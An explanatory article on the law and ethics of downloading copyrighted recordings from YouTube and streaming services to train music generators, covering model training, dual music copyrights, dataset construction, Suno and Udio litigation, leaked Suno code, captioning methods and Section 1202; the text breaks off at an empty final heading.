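# Downloading copyrighted recordings from streaming platforms to train music generators: law and ethics

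## Music generators, recordings and the rights in them

A music generator is a model that produces musical audio from a text prompt, lyrics or another recording. For example, a user types "slow country ballad with pedal steel" and gets a track back. Building such a model takes a very large collection of recorded music. Companies and researchers have copied recordings from YouTube and other streaming services, often without asking the owners, and whether they may do so is disputed in the United States and Europe.

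Training a music generator on a song involves making several copies of it, and the law may treat each copy differently. Each one reproduces two separately owned works, the composition and the sound recording. Developers take the songs from streaming services that permit little beyond listening.

### How a music generator learns

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The developer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the weights reflect patterns in the examples. The U.S. Copyright Office explains this process mostly through language models in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, published in May 2025, but adds that the same principles hold for audio.

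Sound is harder to feed into a model than text, though. A digital recording contains tens of thousands of measurements for every second of music. In *Improving Controllability and Editability for Pretrained Text-to-Music Generation Models*, Zhang (2024) points out that many learning methods can't handle this length and the complex structure of sound over time. Developers therefore compress the audio first.

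MusicLM, a Google system from 2023, is old now but still a good example. It used audio sampled 24,000 times a second (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023). A separate network, called a codec, converted each second of audio into 600 tokens, which are whole numbers from a fixed vocabulary. At that rate, a three-minute song becomes 108,000 tokens, which the codec can turn back into sound close to the original.

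Once a recording is a row of tokens, a model can learn music much as a language model learns text: it predicts the next token, the training program compares the guess with the real recording, and the weights shift a little. The Google team did this in stages. The first stage used a coarser set of tokens, only 25 a second, which carry the long-range structure of a piece. The model estimated

$p(S_t \mid S_{<t}, M)$

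which is the probability of each coarse token $S_t$, given all the coarse tokens before it and a short numerical summary $M$ of what the music is like. Later stages filled in the 600 fine tokens.

Text enters the model through $M$. Recordings with good written descriptions are scarce, and it's hard to describe a piece of music in a few words. Agostinelli and colleagues therefore used another network, which places music and descriptions in one shared space, so that a jazz recording and the words "late-night jazz trio" land near each other. $M$ came from the recording during training, and it comes from the prompt when a user types one. Google's method still needed some paired text, because the shared-space network had itself learned from music clips and their annotations. Other developers instead pair each recording with a caption, from which the model learns to follow prompts.

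Diffusion models are the other large family of generators in Zhang's survey, alongside models that predict tokens. The developer adds random noise to the training examples, and the model learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. To generate something new, the trained model starts with pure noise and a caption, then removes the noise step by step.

Training a music generator takes a large number of recordings. MusicLM's main training set held five million clips totaling 280,000 hours, or about 32 years of continuous listening. The clips averaged a little over three minutes, roughly the length of a pop song. Rightsify, a company that licenses music, told the U.S. Copyright Office that 1,000 songs could train a rudimentary model but that a commercially viable one would need at least a million. Rightsify has an interest in that number being high, but MusicLM used more.

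Music generators need varied training data as well as a large amount of it. A model trained only on solo piano has no examples from which to learn a brass section, and a product that accepts any prompt needs examples of nearly everything users might ask for. Sound quality also matters, which is probably part of the appeal of professionally produced tracks. Zhang suggests that formats that store notes instead of sound, such as MIDI, have played little part in recent text-to-music work largely because far less data exists in those formats than as audio.

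Large figures for training data can make the amount of music a developer needs seem more certain than it is. The U.S. Copyright Office says it is an open question how much data AI models need in general, and cites Cornell researchers who trained an image model on about 70 million openly licensed pictures. They used less than 3 percent of the amount of data used to train Stable Diffusion 2 and reported comparable performance. Because the study tested an image model, it is only weak evidence about music.

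### Two copyrights in one song

The University of Oregon's *The Music Royalty System Today* uses the Eagles' 1972 recording of "Take It Easy" as an example. Jackson Browne and Glenn Frey, who wrote the song, share half of the copyright in the composition (the melody, harmony and lyrics), and the publisher Warner/Chappell Music owns the other half. The band's record company, Asylum Records, owns the copyright in the sound recording, which is the performance fixed on tape. Each time someone buys or streams the track, one royalty goes to the owners of the composition and another to the owner of the recording.

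If a different singer records "Take It Easy", the new sound recording has its own owner, but the composition's owner stays the same.

This split between creators and companies is normal. Songwriters often sign some or all of their rights over to a publisher, and performers often sign theirs over to a label (Ohio State University Libraries, *What is Music Copyright?*). In the United States, the label commonly licenses a recording, regardless of who made it (U.S. Copyright Office, *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid*). A performer who has signed the copyright away can still earn royalties. When a US webcaster plays recordings under the statutory licence, for instance, the copyright owner gets 50 percent of the royalty, the featured artist gets 45 percent, and backing singers and session players share the remaining 5 percent.

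Copying one audio file into a training set therefore copies two works, the recording and the song. A deal with a label covers the recording, but the publisher can still object. US law offers no easy way around negotiation. It has compulsory licences, which owners cannot normally refuse, but they were not made for copying recordings into a training set. One lets people make and distribute their own audio versions of a song, and the other covers webcasting and some satellite and cable radio.

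Copyright begins as soon as someone fixes a work in a file or on paper, without any paperwork, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright* says that the owner of a US work must register it before suing in federal court. The timing of registration also affects whether the owner can claim statutory damages, which are sums set by law that don't require proof of actual loss. Musicians who release tracks on their own can easily overlook registration.

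Under US law, the soundtrack of a music video or online video counts as part of the audiovisual work and not as a "sound recording", as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration for Sound Recordings* explains. This applies to a lot of the music on YouTube. Copyright law still protects the soundtrack as part of the video, so the rule changes the legal category more than the need for permission.

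### Who the parties are

Suno, a Massachusetts startup, lets users generate songs from prompts. Its June 2026 funding round raised more than $400 million, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). Udio runs a similar service.

The three major record companies on the other side, Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group, no longer act together. Udio signed deals with Universal and Warner in 2025, and Suno settled with Warner the same year. In September 2026 Suno launched models developed with Warner and two other music companies, BMG and Believe, and said it would retire its older ones, according to Constantin (2026) in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*. Universal and Sony remained in dispute with Suno, including over the new models, Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and UMG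 say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*.

Independent musicians often own their recordings and sometimes their compositions, but they lack the bargaining power that a major label gets from its catalogue. Reuters reports that more than 1,800 of them support class actions against Suno and Udio.

Collecting societies, such as GEMA in Germany, license compositions on behalf of many songwriters and publishers. The best-known societies in the United States, ASCAP and BMI, license only public performance, so a licence from either would not by itself authorise copying a song for training.

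Academic dataset builders are researchers who collect music, or links to it, along with descriptions, and publish the dataset for others to use. Most of them sell nothing, but companies can train models on the datasets they release.

### Streaming a track and holding a file

When someone streams a song, the service sends the audio in pieces and the player turns them into sound, leaving the listener with no file to open in another program. Subscribers who save a song for offline listening usually get a file that works only inside the app. Someone who has an ordinary .mp3 or .wav file can copy it, convert it, cut it up and play it anywhere.

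Training a music generator calls for permanent files. MusicLM's developers went through their collection several times, taking random excerpts of 30, 10 and 3 seconds for the different stages of training. This would be difficult to do through a browser player. Stream ripping provides the necessary files by saving permanent copies from a service that offers only streaming.

Streaming services' terms give listeners a narrow permission. Spotify's *Terms of Use* grant a "limited, non-exclusive, revocable permission" to make personal, non-commercial use of the service and its content. Spotify and its licensors keep ownership of every copy. Spotify's *Developer Policy* bars outside programmers from training AI models on Spotify content.

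YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023) allow users to watch and listen for personal, non-commercial purposes. Users may not download or reproduce anything unless the service expressly allows it or YouTube and, where applicable, the rights holders have agreed in writing. The terms also prohibit bypassing features that restrict copying, and they prohibit automated access except by public search engines that follow YouTube's instructions to crawlers.

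A musician who uploads a song to YouTube keeps ownership of it and gives other users a licence to use it only through YouTube's own features, such as playback and embedding. The terms state that this licence gives no right to use the material independently of the service, so making a song free to hear does not give others permission to take a file of it. AI developers often describe their training data as "publicly available", but the U.S. Copyright Office cautions that the phrase is not a synonym for "authorized". It may mean only that the material was on the internet.

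Breaking a service's terms is a breach of contract with that service. Separate rules determine whether it also infringes copyright or violates the US law against bypassing technical protections.

### Where copies arise

Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work, subject to exceptions, so a lawyer looking at a music generator will want to know how many times each recording was copied and by whom. The U.S. Copyright Office goes through AI development in roughly this order:

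1. Download. The developer saves a recording from a website or streaming service. With a stream, this is also the point at which the software may bypass a technical protection.
2. Storage and preparation. The developer moves files between storage systems, converts them to other formats and makes filtered or edited versions, with new copies at each turn. Deleting everything after training does not cure an infringement, in the Office's view, and major developers reportedly often keep their datasets for later projects anyway.
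3. Training. The developer copies the dataset to faster storage, and the computers then load works in batches. The batch copies may be too brief to count, since US law asks for more than a "transitory duration" (one appeals court thought 1.2 seconds in a buffer too short). The copy on fast storage has no such excuse.
4. The model itself. Suppose a model can produce a near-copy of a training work that the user did not supply. The Office reasons that the work must then exist in some form in the weights, and that copying those weights could infringe, even if the company doing it had no part in the training. How much models retain in this way is disputed.
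5. The output. A generated track may come close to an existing one. It might repeat the melody or lyrics with new sounds, which points to the composition, or it might reproduce the recorded sounds too.

Commenters disagreed about whether to judge these steps one at a time. Rightsify told the Office that training sets exist to build commercial models, so only the end purpose should matter and the intermediate steps need no separate analysis. The Office said that different uses need separate consideration, but always in light of the overall use they serve. Under this approach, a developer could have a good defence for the training run and a much weaker one for how it got the files.

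## How training collections are built from playlists and video platforms

Companies that sell music generators seldom explain how they gathered their recordings. Academic researchers are more open. In 2023, a team from ETH Zürich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and IIT Kharagpur presented Moûsai, a diffusion model that generates several minutes of stereo music from a text prompt. The team published its procedure for gathering recordings and the code for it.

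### One dataset, step by step

Moûsai's developers needed pairs of music and text. Schneider, Kamal and colleagues (2023), in *Moûsai*, complain that the existing open datasets covered either a few instruments or too few genres. They built their own, called TEXT2MUSIC, as follows:

1. They checked copyright rules and concluded that an EU exemption for scientific research covered the copying.
2. They followed Spotify's top recommendations to seven very large playlists, with about 7,000 tracks each on average.
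3. They went through every track, searched YouTube for the name of the music and downloaded the audio.
4. They turned each track's metadata (title, artist, album, genre and year) into its text description.
5. They put the collection code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, so that other researchers could gather new data with it.

The team used Spotify to choose what to collect and YouTube to get the audio. This division is convenient for a developer because Spotify labels its tracks neatly but keeps them inside its app. Anyone can find almost any song by searching YouTube, though the labels there are messier.

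Some of the reported numbers are consistent with each other. Seven playlists of 7,000 tracks each make 49,000 tracks, close to the 50,000 pairs that Schneider and colleagues report. They put the total length at 2,500 hours, a plausible average of three minutes a track.

The genre table doesn't match the figure of 50,000 tracks. Its six rows add up to 20,063 pieces and its percentages to 100, so it seems to describe the whole dataset. If 20,063 pieces filled 2,500 hours, the average track would last seven and a half minutes, which is hard to believe of a collection dominated by pop, electronic music and rock. At three minutes each, they would fill only about 1,000 hours. Perhaps most tracks had no genre label, the table describes an earlier version, or the team set out to collect 50,000 tracks and many downloads failed. Schneider and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy when they describe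 the dataset. They also name electronic, hip hop, metal and pop as its four most common genres, although the table lists more rock than metal and hip hop combined. The size of TEXT2MUSIC is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more, even though its creators were unusually open about how they made it.

TEXT2MUSIC was small even for its time. Schneider and colleagues list 70,000 hours of training data for Jukebox, an OpenAI music model from 2020, and they suggest 50,000 to 100,000 hours for future work. The procedure sets no limit on the size of a collection, since a longer list of titles gives a bigger one.

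### Wrong songs, repeats and skew

The YouTube search is the weakest step. For a single song, YouTube may have the official video, a live performance, another singer's cover and a fan's sped-up edit. Unrelated songs can also share a title. A program that works through tens of thousands of tracks has to pick one result for each, and nobody listens to check that it picked the right recording.

When a playlist track is matched to the wrong recording, the model learns a false connection between the text and the sound. The mistake can also change whose rights are involved, because a cover, for instance, has a different recording owner from the track on the playlist. A playlist is therefore weak evidence of exactly which recordings a developer copied.

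*SLEEPING-DISCO 9M* (2025), a large dataset for music modelling, was built by searching YouTube for songs and scoring how closely each video's title matched the search. A search for Ashwin Mentoor's "Messing With My Head" returned the same singer covering "Ghost Of Me", with a score of 0.78. A search for "Biru" by OAG found the right song but scored only 0.77, so any cut-off that accepted the correct video would have accepted the wrong one too. Video titles and descriptions were also compared to check that each result was relevant, which may have caught some errors.

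The collection may also contain repeats, because a hit song can be on several of the seven playlists, and the single and the album version can lead to the same video. Schneider and colleagues don't mention removing repeats when they describe the collection. Unless repeats are removed, a song collected three times has three times the influence on training.

Playlists also skew the collection. Pop, electronic music and rock make up 64 percent of the pieces in TEXT2MUSIC's genre table, while all genres outside the five it names make up 23 percent. Metal outnumbers hip hop by more than two to one, which probably reflects which seven playlists the team picked more than what people listen to.

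### What Suno and Udio have admitted

Suno's public account of its sources became more specific over two years. The major record companies sued it in June 2024. In its first answer, that August, Suno said its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, tens of millions of recordings, according to 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained*. Suno did not name any particular website.

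The labels then used discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must answer the other's questions and hand over evidence, to ask how Suno had acquired the data. Suno replied in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio files from YouTube with open-source tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP, according to *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026) by F. Dennis Saylor, the federal judge hearing the case in Massachusetts. YT-DLP downloads audio and video from YouTube and other sites, and YT-DL is an older tool of the same kind.

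On 1 September 2026, Suno (2026) admitted in a formal pleading that it had obtained audio from YouTube with YT-DLP and used it as training data. This time it didn't mention YT-DL, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* points out. Suno repeated the admission on 20 October in its answer to the labels' second suit, which covers 60,202 more recordings. PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, summarises that answer in *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026).

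Suno admits showing its model "tens of millions of instances" of recordings from publicly available sources, but it doesn't say how many came from YouTube. Those instances could include several files of the same song. Suno also denies acting unlawfully and says it doesn't know enough to confirm which of the recordings the labels own.

Udio (2026) also admitted, in its April 2026 answer to Sony, that it took training audio from YouTube. It used YT-DLP for "some of its training data", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio admits to scraping YouTube audio for AI training*. It may therefore have had other sources or used other tools.

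In Germany, the collecting society GEMA has sued Suno over specific songs. Both sides accept that Suno trained on six well-known works, according to *GEMA v. Suno*, an entry in the law firm CMS's case tracker. CMS also says Suno extracted the material from YouTube by stream ripping.

Both companies used a download tool, but how these tools work is less clear. The labels allege that YouTube gives every video two addresses, one for the page viewers see and one for the media file, and hides the second behind a changing code called the "rolling cipher". They say YT-DL and YT-DLP get around the cipher and save the file directly. Saylor took these allegations as true for his ruling, as judges must at that stage, but wrote that it was not yet clear whether the tools use a key that YouTube issues, bypass the cipher altogether or do something in between. Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying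 Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, similarly concluded in the Udio case in New York that the complaint didn't explain YouTube's protections well enough to classify them.

### The leaked Suno code

Suno's admissions give no breakdown by source. The only public breakdown comes from a theft. A hacker broke into Suno and passed data to the technology news site 404 Media, including source code that appears to date from 2023 and 2024. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, published in July 2026, quotes comments in the code that give the length of nine datasets:

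| Name in the code | Likely source | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | YouTube Music, judging by the name | 152,162 |
| youtube_music | YouTube Music | 113,879 |
| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock music library | 62,117 |
| imslp | International Music Score Library Project | 19,514 |
| genius_hq | Genius, a lyrics site | 17,615 |
| deezer | Deezer, a subscription streaming service | 12,287 |
| jamendo | Jamendo, a music licensing platform | 3,726 |
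| free sound | Freesound, a sound library | 410 |
| musescore_lyrics | MuseScore, a sheet-music site | 103 |

The total is 381,813 hours, or more than 43 years of continuous listening. The datasets may share some recordings, especially the two from YouTube Music, so the amount of distinct music could be much lower.

According to another file, Suno had taken in 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music. If this count and the 113,879 hours describe the same collection, the average clip lasted about three minutes and 24 seconds, which suggests that the clips were whole songs. The 113,879 hours alone are more than 45 times the length of TEXT2MUSIC. The nine datasets together are about 150 times its length and also exceed MusicLM's 280,000 hours.

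Even so, the leaked list looks incomplete. At the same average length, 381,813 hours would be about 6.7 million tracks, but Suno has admitted to tens of millions of recordings. The code may date from when Suno was still collecting, or the hacker may have obtained only part of it.

Other parts of the code show some of Suno's collection methods. *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*, Music Business Worldwide's summary of the leak and Suno's response, describes YouTube searches for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to get isolated vocals. Suno also collected songs from YouTube through Bright Data's proxies, which pass on requests so that they seem to come from somewhere else. For speech, the code drew up a list of about 420,000 podcasts and tried to download roughly a million hours of audio. 404 Media couldn't tell from the files how Suno had taken material from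 the platforms other than YouTube.

Suno told 404 Media that it discovered and quickly contained a "limited security incident" in November 2025. A spokesperson said the stolen material was mainly "outdated source code that is no longer in use", and Suno had already disclosed that it trained on publicly available music files from the open internet.

The leak may still be relevant even if this reply is accurate. Suno released version 3 of its model in March 2024, version 3.5 that May and version 4 in November. The code from 2023 and 2024 is now outdated, but it was written while Suno was building the models that the labels sued over. The reply weakens any claim about Suno's current models, particularly the licensed ones from September 2026. The leaked comments are informal programmers' notes that show what someone at Suno recorded at the time, and no court has tested the figures.

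In its 2024 answer, Suno said it had gathered files while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like", but Music Business Worldwide notes that Deezer and Pond5 both require payment for access. Suno's statement could still be accurate if it took only material that those sites let anyone hear, such as previews, though the number of hours alone can't show whether it did.

### What music owners say they found

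Before suing Suno, the record companies asked it for a list of its training material, and Suno refused. They then entered prompts that described famous songs by their decade, topic, genre and type of artist, and listened for outputs that resembled the originals. This gave them 560 recordings for their first complaint, according to Universal Music Group and Sony Music's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026). A close resemblance is only indirect evidence that a particular recording was in the training data, since songs in the same style have a lot in common.

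From April 2025, as part of discovery, Suno let the labels inspect its training data in a secure room at its lawyers' office. After months of argument over the procedure, the labels' experts spent two weeks there computing a fingerprint, a compact summary of how a recording sounds, for each audio file. They sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic, a company that compares them with a database of recordings supplied by copyright owners. Because the comparison uses sound, it can identify a track even if the file has the wrong title.

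UMG and Sony Music say the experts finished in January 2026 and matched the data to "millions" of recordings that the labels had supplied to the database. The labels asked to add 61,026 of these to the lawsuit, calling that a small fraction of the total. Saylor denied the request but left them free to try again. A second suit over 60,202 recordings followed.

This is better evidence than the prompts, though the labels ran the analysis and the public can't check it. The number of fingerprints is blacked out in the filing. Suno has asked the court to keep the number of its training files secret, arguing that disclosure would harm it competitively, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno moves to keep size of its AI training data sealed*. It hasn't asked the court to keep secret which recordings the labels say they found.

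Sony Music (2026) says a similar analysis of Udio's data identified hundreds of thousands of Sony's recordings. Udio had already conceded that its training data "presumably" included recordings owned by the labels.

Two other companies accuse Suno of using sources besides YouTube. Reservoir, a music publisher, sued Suno in October 2026 over 1,050 compositions. It alleges that Suno used Bright Data's tools to get past logins, paywalls and bot defences on licensed streaming and lyrics platforms, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026). If this is true, Suno's statement about abiding by paywalls is false. The allegation is unproven so far, and the leaked mentions of Bright Data concern only YouTube.

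Jamendo sued in June 2026, alleging that Suno trained on a dataset of roughly 55,600 tracks that Jamendo had licensed only for non-commercial academic use, Music Business Worldwide reports. The leaked code offers some support for this claim, as it lists 3,726 hours of audio from Jamendo. Spread over 55,600 tracks, that averages about four minutes each, a plausible length for complete songs. This doesn't prove that the two collections are the same.

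### Datasets that contain only links

Researchers can share a music collection without distributing the recordings by publishing a list of links. The list might give each song's title, artist and YouTube address, and anyone who wants the audio has to download it. The Million Song Dataset was already leaving out the audio in 2011, before today's music generators existed.

*DISCO-10M* (2023) is much larger, with 15,296,232 clips by 400,047 artists. It aimed to give music researchers the kind of huge public collection that image researchers already had. The dataset contains no audio, but it includes embeddings, which are rows of numbers that summarise how clips sound. These were computed with CLAP, an open model that relates sound to text. Computing an embedding requires access to the sound, so a dataset released without audio can still depend on somebody having processed the recordings.

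DISCO-10M also had the matching problem, because its song information came from Spotify and had to be matched to videos on YouTube. LAION (2024), a German non-profit that publishes large AI datasets, tried to fix this with LAION-DISCO-12M, which took both the song details and the links from YouTube Music through a recursive search from artist to artist. The dataset lists 12,648,485 songs. At the average length of Suno's leaked YouTube clips, these would run to more than 700,000 hours, nearly twice the total in the leaked code.

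Taking a song's details and its video from the same service prevents the details from being attached to another song's video. The collection can still contain duplicates, because YouTube Music can list the same recording on a single, an album and a compilation.

The Decoder reports that LAION provides links and song details but no music files, and disclaims responsibility for the linked content. With a link-only dataset, each user who downloads the songs makes a new set of copies. One shared list could lead to hundreds of separate copies of a popular track, most of them made by people its owner will never hear about. When an uploader deletes a video, later users can't download it, but earlier users may still have the file. Two laboratories that say they trained on the same link-only dataset may therefore have used different music.

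### The copy of Spotify's catalogue

Anna's Archive, a group best known for its search engine for pirated books, announced in December 2025 that it had copied much of Spotify. It said it had about 86 million audio files and metadata for about 256 million tracks. Spotify confirmed that someone had scraped its metadata and bypassed its protections to access some of the audio.

Such a collection would spare a developer most of the work that Moûsai's team did. The files would come with Spotify's own song details, so the developer would not have to search YouTube and risk downloading the wrong version. The collection would also include many more obscure recordings than seven playlists could.

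None of the filings described above shows Suno or Udio training on this copy. It is also an unlikely source for the collections at issue, because the labels began inspecting Suno's data in April 2025, eight months before the announcement, and the leaked code is even older. The dates don't show whether Suno, Udio or other developers have used the copy since.

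## How track metadata becomes the text a model learns from

A model can't learn what "slow country ballad with pedal steel" means from recordings alone, so many developers add captions. How they write the captions affects how well the generator follows prompts and whether a user can ask it for a particular artist.

### How text steers the music

In Moûsai, Schneider and colleagues pass each caption through T5, an existing language model, which converts the words into numbers. During training, the music model receives those numbers as it removes noise from a recording. If the caption helps it predict the clean sound, training strengthens the connection between the caption and the sound. For example, if the word "reggae" appears beside hundreds of recordings with guitar on the offbeat, the model makes smaller errors when it predicts offbeat guitar for that word.

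The team hid the caption in about one in ten training examples, so the model learned to work both with a caption and without one. In the standard version of this technique, called classifier-free guidance, the program then generates music by calculating

$\hat{v} = v_0 + w\,(v_c - v_0)$

where $v_0$ is the model's prediction without a caption, $v_c$ is its prediction with one, and $w$ is a strength that the developer sets. With $w = 1$, the result is the ordinary captioned prediction. A higher $w$ exaggerates whatever sets music with that caption apart from music in general. If the caption is a singer's name, and the model has learned what the name goes with, the formula exaggerates whatever makes that singer distinctive.

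### Four ways to write a caption

Take an invented track: "Salt Road", a 2019 folk song by a singer called Mirela Voss, from the album *Low Tide*. Voss sings quietly over fingerpicked guitar, and a cello comes in under the voice. Here is how four methods might caption it:

| Method | Caption for "Salt Road" |
|---|---|
| Join the metadata fields | Salt Road, Mirela Voss, Low Tide, folk, 2019 |
| Ask a musician to describe it | A woman sings softly, close to the microphone, over fingerpicked acoustic guitar. A cello enters with long, low notes. It sounds homemade and a little sad. |
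| Give a language model some tags | A mellow acoustic folk song with female vocals and gentle piano. |
| Let an audio model listen, then add metadata | A slow, calm folk song with a soft female voice, acoustic guitar and cello. |

Joining the fields, as Moûsai's team did, takes almost no work because the developer already has them. The resulting text identifies the track precisely but describes its sound in one word, "folk". A model trained this way can learn what "cello" means only if the word appears in enough titles and album names, or if T5 represents it similarly to words that do.

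Musicians write much better descriptions, but slowly. Google's MusicLM team had them describe about 5,500 ten-second clips for a dataset called MusicCaps. *The Internet Archive Music Dataset* (Stamatiadis, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) puts the length of MusicCaps at 14 hours and notes that human-written collections are small and mainly serve to test models. The paper's own dataset has 4.1 million captions, more than 700 times as many as MusicCaps.

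LP-MusicCaps reached 513,977 captions by giving a language model tags from Last.fm, a site where listeners label songs. The model writes fluent sentences without access to the audio. For a song tagged "folk", "acoustic", "female vocalists" and "mellow", it might add a piano because mellow folk songs often have one, even if the recording has none. Real metadata is also often incomplete and inconsistent, as *JamendoMaxCaps* (Roy, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes.

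The fourth method starts with the sound. Stamatiadis and colleagues took 548,000 music files from the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library to which anyone can upload, and cut them into 30-second segments. They captioned each segment in three steps:

1. TinyMU, a small model that takes in audio and produces text, writes a rough caption. For "Salt Road", it might mistake the cello for a violin.
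2. Five classifiers estimate attributes such as instruments, genre and mood. Each suggests up to five tags, and the program drops any with a probability below 5 percent.
3. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, combines the rough caption with the tags and whatever the uploader wrote about the music. If the uploader mentioned a cello, the language model can correct the violin.

Roy and colleagues also used an audio model, Qwen2-Audio, to caption more than 200,000 instrumental tracks from Jamendo. About 93 percent of the tracks had gaps in their metadata. For each of these, a program found the ten most similar songs, and a language model inferred the missing genre, tempo or mood from them. The completed metadata accompanies the caption but doesn't change it.

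Album reviews are another source of text. *AllMusicCaps* (Alonso-Jiménez, Lizarraga-Seijas and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn 94,041 reviews from the website AllMusic into captions for 245,346 tracks. Reviewers use phrases like "raspy vocals", which tag-based captions tend to lack. The team trained a music search model, not a generator, on these captions. Adding them to existing training text raised the model's score from 15.1 to 18.8 on one set of human-written descriptions, where 100 would mean the right track always came first. On MusicCaps, the score rose only from 7.2 to 7.3.

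### How good the machine captions are

Stamatiadis and colleagues scored 1,500 of their segments and 1,500 from JamendoMaxCaps with a formula called the CAF-Score:

$\text{CAF} = 0.8\,S + 0.2\,F$

$S$ measures how closely the caption matches the audio, according to a model that places sound and text in one shared space. $F$, a grade from another audio model, also reflects how well the caption reads. The new captions scored 55.6 and the JamendoMaxCaps captions 52.3. When the team calculated $S$ with a different model, the new captions led by only 35.5 to 35.4, so the two sets are probably about equally good. The two sets also describe different music, which may be easier or harder to caption.

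The machine captions did worse against MusicCaps, scoring 66 on $F$ alone, compared with 84 for the human captions. Stamatiadis and colleagues conclude that their captions are not far behind, but that conclusion depends on a formula in which $F$ has only a fifth of the weight.

The team also asked 20 volunteers to rate 100 captions from 1 to 5, with two people rating each caption. The averages were 4.24 for correctness and 4.35 for completeness. Volunteers saw the human-written MusicCaps captions only as practice, so the test can't show whether people prefer them. The team defined a complete caption as one that covers genre, mood and instrumentation, so a caption with no artist or title could get full marks.

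Roy and colleagues didn't test their captions, because they considered Qwen2-Audio an established model. They did test the filled-in metadata, by having the system guess values they already knew. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, the guesses scored 0.73 for speed, 0.58 for genre and 0.38 for tags such as mood. Fifteen listeners rated the mood tags more favorably, at 5.6 out of 7. Both results could be right, since a listener may accept "dreamy" for a track that its uploader called "peaceful".

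### When artist names stay in the captions

Suppose a training set contains forty songs by Mirela Voss, each with the singer's name in the caption. The name is then the best clue to the singer's voice, so the model can reduce its errors by connecting the two. A user who later types "Mirela Voss" may get something close to that voice, even if the developer never intended imitation, because the connection comes from joining the metadata fields into captions. The connection would be much weaker for a singer with one song in the set.

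A title, artist, album and year together identify a single recording, so using them in a prompt might help a user get the model to reproduce it.

Captions with names also make it easier to find out what a developer copied. Anyone who reads TEXT2MUSIC's captions can see which songs its creators were looking for, although a bad YouTube match may have paired a caption with the wrong recording. The record companies suing Suno had to compare audio fingerprints instead.

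### When developers take the names out

One of the two methods used to create AllMusicCaps uses a language model instructed to extract descriptions of the sound and leave out album and artist names. But Alonso-Jiménez and colleagues first trained their search model on 6.5 million tracks with raw text from YouTube and Discogs, a database of music releases. YouTube descriptions often include the artist's name, so a developer who wants to keep names out of a model has to check the text used at every stage of training.

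Even with every name removed, the model is still trained on Voss's recordings and can learn how the voice sounds, though it has no direct label for the voice. Users can try to describe the voice instead of naming Voss, so removing names should reduce imitation on request but not end it.

Removing artist names makes the music harder to trace and credit. Stamatiadis and colleagues compared artist and file names with MusicBrainz, an open music database, to look for files that uploaders had wrongly declared free to share. They flagged a file as very likely copyrighted if its match had an ISWC, the international code for a registered composition. This check wouldn't work on anonymous files, and nobody could credit or pay the performers without identifying the music by its sound.

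A developer can avoid most of this trade-off by keeping names in a separate file that isn't used for training. The Internet Archive dataset comes close, since its captions focus on genre, mood and instruments while the original metadata stays with the files. But uploaders' descriptions are used unedited to write the captions, so some names may end up in them.

### Copyright in the captions

Copyright doesn't protect single facts, such as a song's title or release year. In the United States, anyone may copy a metadata entry like "Salt Road, Mirela Voss, Low Tide, folk, 2019", even if copying the recording it describes would infringe. In the European Union, however, a separate database right may stop someone from extracting a substantial part of a catalogue of such facts.

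Copyright may well protect a musician's description, a review or a set of lyrics. AllMusicCaps rewrites its reviews, which reduces the risk of infringement, but the method that leaves out names first copies passages word for word. Captions written by a language model probably have no US copyright, because US law requires a human author. They could still infringe if they repeated protected text from a review.

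The songwriter David Woulard and other independent musicians are suing Suno in Illinois, accusing it of copying lyrics on a large scale (Loevy & Loevy, *Complaint*, 2025). They allege that Suno took the lyrics from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes lyrics sites such as Genius and AZLyrics.

### Section 1202 and missing names

Removing names from metadata can create a separate legal problem. Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title and the names of its author, performer and owner when they accompany a copy. It forbids removing this information without permission or supplying false information. For removal, a plaintiff must show that the defendant acted intentionally and had reason to know that the removal would enable or hide infringement. Statutory damages start at $2,500 per violation, so a million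 violations would cost at least $2.5 billion.

Woulard and the other musicians allege that Suno removed, altered or falsified this information, hiding the origin of their works and making it harder to license them or enforce their rights.

A Section 1202 claim is stronger against some captioning methods than others. Moûsai's captions keep the title and author, so they give a plaintiff little basis for a claim. A developer who discards the song details and keeps only the audio and "a slow, calm folk song" looks more exposed. The developer might answer that the title was on YouTube's page and never in the audio file, or that it left names out to prevent imitation. Developers face a tradeoff, because the captions that best preserve credit also make it easiest for users to ask for a particular artist.

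Early rulings on section 1202 and AI training came from cases about text models, and the judges disagreed. In *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), Colleen McMahon dismissed a claim by news publishers because they hadn't shown that removing copyright information from their articles caused concrete harm. Jed Rakoff let a similar claim proceed in *The Intercept v. OpenAI* (2025). In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because its training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, so removing the information couldn't have hidden an infringement. If other judges follow Chhabria, claims like Woulard's will largely depend on whether training a music generator is fair use.

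### Names, voices and likenesses

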